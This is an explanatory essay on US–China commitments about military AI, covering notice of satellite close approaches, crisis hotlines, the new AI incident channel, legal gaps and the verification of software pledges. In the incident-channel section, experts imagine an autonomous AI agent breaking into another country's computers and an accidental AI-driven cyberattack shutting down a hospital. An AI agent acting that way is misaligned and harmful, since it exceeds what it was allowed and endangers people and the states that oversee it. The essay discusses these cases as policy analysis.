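Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, was more general. It said Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

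Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Its scope depends largely on what counts as "major". An air strike probably qualifies, but an army might not count jamming a satellite or altering a file on one.

A rule about force also does not cover most of what satellites do by themselves. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a hypothetical satellite whose collision-avoidance model malfunctions, so that it dodges debris that was never a threat and hits a working satellite. Nobody used force, but the other satellite's owner might not believe that. At a UN conference in September 2025, panellists recommended human oversight of collision avoidance and other critical operations (Mai and Mathe, 2025, *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report*). Such oversight would prevent some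 accidents but would be hard to combine with the quick reactions a satellite may need to survive an attack.

### Notice of close approaches and faults

A satellite that approaches another may be there to inspect, repair or damage it, and it's often technically difficult to tell which. Panellists at the conference thought advance notice and direct contact between operators could prevent misunderstandings. A third country may misread an approach even when both owners have agreed to it, so the notice should go to more than the two operators.

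How much a notice reveals depends on how many operators give one. The next table assumes that 5% of close approaches are hostile and that hostile operators send a false, innocent-looking notice 30% of the time.

| Share of innocent approaches announced | Chance an announced approach is hostile | Chance an unannounced approach is hostile |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3% | 7% |
| 90% | 2% | 27% |
| 99% | 2% | 79% |

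Asking operators to give notice before a satellite approaches another does little to expose those who lie about their intentions. As more innocent operators give notice, the chance that an announced approach is hostile falls from about 3% to 2%, so a false notice becomes slightly more believable. The main effect is to make unannounced approaches suspicious. This gives the other side earlier warning of a real attack, but once nearly everyone gives notice, an operator that forgets to do so could cause a crisis.

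Telling others about a satellite's planned maneuver costs little money, but it reveals where the satellite is going and sometimes why. Mai and Mathe report that national security, commercial secrecy and the technical gap between richer and poorer space powers limit what operators share.

A state could also report its own faults. If a satellite failed and its owner said at once that it suspected a broken part, the rival would have less reason to fear retaliation for sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war.

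A government that reports a fault in its warning system may reveal to its enemy that it cannot detect an attack. It would probably be willing to report a false alarm that has ended, but much less willing to report a satellite that is still out of action. Reports of false alarms are still useful, because a rival that has just seen bombers starting their engines can learn why.

### Crisis channels between militaries

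A crisis channel lets leaders or officers ask about an event before they react to it. It can reduce misreading but doesn't change what either side would gain from attacking. Its usefulness also depends on whether the other side can offer more than a denial.

Technical staff who can exchange and check evidence about a satellite failure are more useful than a faster telephone link, because good evidence can reduce suspicion much more than a denial can. Suppose a satellite fails and its owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is responsible. An innocent rival would deny it, but a guilty one would also deny it at least 95% of the time, so a denial lowers the estimate only to about 49%. If the rival instead offers evidence that every innocent government could supply but only a fifth of guilty ones could fake, such as tracking data from its own radars, the estimate falls to about 17%.

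Channels also tend to close when relations are worst. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

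Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A working group on the subject first met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

### Whether the AI incident channel covers space

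At the same September summit, the two governments announced a separate channel for AI incidents. An earlier attempt at talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, had gone badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a new AI safety channel between them. The White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage mentions space, nor does ABC News' report of the summit, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

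The United States and China have agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither has published a definition of the incidents it covers, so it is unclear whether one involving a satellite would count. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. On 10 November Bessent described it as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).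 Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not settle these points.

The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents, and experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal mainly with AI systems that do harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger for using it is an autonomous AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks that use AI, and says both countries' leaders should quickly be told of any incident affecting nuclear command.

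An AI agent breaking into a satellite control centre would fit most of these descriptions. An attack on a satellite's learned model fits less well, because the AI is the victim and the attacker might be a person with a stolen password. A solar storm that made the same model fail would not be an AI incident in the usual sense, though it could cause just as much alarm.

Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. The rules for companies would have to cover satellite operators as well as AI laboratories before the channel could help much with incidents in space. For now, the military working group seems a more natural place to discuss a satellite incident, since it deals with crises whatever their cause.

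### Pledges to leave warning systems alone

States could promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command and warning systems by any means, including cyberattack. Such a pledge would lower the gain from striking first only if both sides kept it in a crisis. It could reduce misreading even in peacetime, because intelligence services might decide that access to a warning satellite was no longer worth the risk of discovery.

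The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is an older model for this kind of promise. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's means of checking compliance, which included satellites. Both countries benefited from this mutual monitoring because each wanted to know that the other was keeping to the treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

States making a similar pledge today would have to specify which satellites it protected. If it covered satellites that also support conventional forces, an enemy losing a conventional war would have a strong reason to break it. If it covered only satellites used for nuclear missions, states would have to separate those missions from conventional ones and identify the protected satellites. A state might also be tempted to give a conventional satellite a minor nuclear task to bring it under the pledge.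 China and the United States have announced no such pledge for satellites.

### What the law covers

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in June 2025 that no legally binding rule explicitly covers the use of AI in outer space. That doesn't seem to have changed as of late November 2026. The US–China announcements are political commitments, and the public accounts of them don't mention space.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to act in space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but it is unclear whether secretly altering a satellite's machine-learning model counts as force if nothing breaks. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations cover harmful interference, so they are more relevant to jamming than to a change in software.

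Liability law leaves another gap. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage that its space object causes on Earth, regardless of fault. For damage in orbit, it pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. If an onboard model steers one satellite into another, lawyers would have to decide whether the operator, the model's developer or the state that licensed the launch was to blame. The convention therefore does little to help a victim quickly establish that a collision was an accident.

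Laws on AI leave out much of its military use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The AI treaty adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024 concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

UN diplomats have discussed an arms race in space since 1978, but Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found that AI had not been raised as a concern in those talks. Separate UN discussions on AI have hardly touched on space. States have found it easier to support general statements. In December 2024, the General Assembly acknowledged that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for another resolution. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, so neither one prevents interference with satellites.

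Governments seem unlikely to agree soon on a binding treaty covering machine learning in satellite systems, since they still struggle to agree on nuclear weapons after decades of negotiation. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

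### Why promises about software are hard to check

A pledge not to tamper with satellites is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which a state can count from orbit. It can't count the intrusion tools on its rival's computers, so it has almost nothing to inspect until somebody breaks the pledge. Even then, the victim has to rule out a fault and identify the culprit.

Digital fingerprints could help a little. A government could give its rival a fingerprint of its warning software without revealing the software itself. If a dispute arose later, it could show the software to a trusted inspector, who would check it against the fingerprint. A match would prove that the software had existed in that form when the fingerprint was shared, but not that the satellite was running it.

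It is hard to prove that a model is robust. A state might want to discourage attacks on its satellites by showing a rival that they would be useless. If it tried 300 attacks chosen at random from some family and all of them failed, it could be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. The tests would provide little evidence about other kinds of attack. A rival that watched the tests could learn which attacks came closest to working, but if it saw only the result, it would have no particular reason to believe it.

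Secrecy avoids this problem but creates another. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega warn that if states do not understand each other's AI-enabled space systems, each may see the other's as a threat and respond in kind. A government that says nothing about its software leaves its rival to guess whether a satellite can attack by itself.

States could safely disclose which decisions they reserve for people and which independent sensors must confirm a warning, without publishing a model's weights. A rival couldn't verify all of this, but a false statement would be awkward to maintain if allied officers and contractors knew the truth. Spare satellites are easier to verify because a rival can count them with a telescope. But spares that run the same model as the other satellites give no protection against a flaw in that model. A second model gives some protection, but it deters a rival only if the rival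 believes it exists.

### When AI could steady a crisis

AI might also make a crisis safer by detecting interference sooner. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega suggest that it could recognise jamming or spoofing without human help when a satellite is out of contact with the ground. An officer who learned within seconds that somebody was feeding a satellite false signals would have good reason to doubt its warning.

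In the earlier example, spoofing raised the satellite's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, so only 9% of its warnings were true. The next table adds a detector that recognises 90% of spoofing and wrongly reports spoofing 1% of the time. The table assumes the satellite can still detect real missiles during interference.

| After a missile warning, the detector reports | Chance of attack if the enemy never interferes during a real attack | Chance of attack if the enemy interferes during half of real attacks |
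|---|---:|---:|
| Interference | 0.1% | 5% |
| No interference | 34% | 22% |

In the first column, the detector is very useful because a report of interference almost rules out an attack. But an enemy who knew that leaders reasoned this way could spoof the satellite just before launching real missiles, and the leaders might dismiss the warning. The second column is therefore more realistic. There, a report of interference still makes an attack less likely than the warning alone would suggest, but officers would need to check other sensors before standing down.

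The detector also has to fail independently of the system it monitors. If both use the same receiver or the same pretrained model, one attack may compromise both, and the lack of an alert from the detector will then make a false warning more convincing. An intruder could also make the detector report interference that isn't happening, which would lead officers to distrust a satellite that is working properly.

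Commanders must also let officers use the time the detector saves rather than set an earlier deadline. Officers need evidence they can check, such as a signal arriving from the wrong direction, and not only a score. They could pass the same evidence to the other government through a crisis channel, where it would be more convincing than an accusation.
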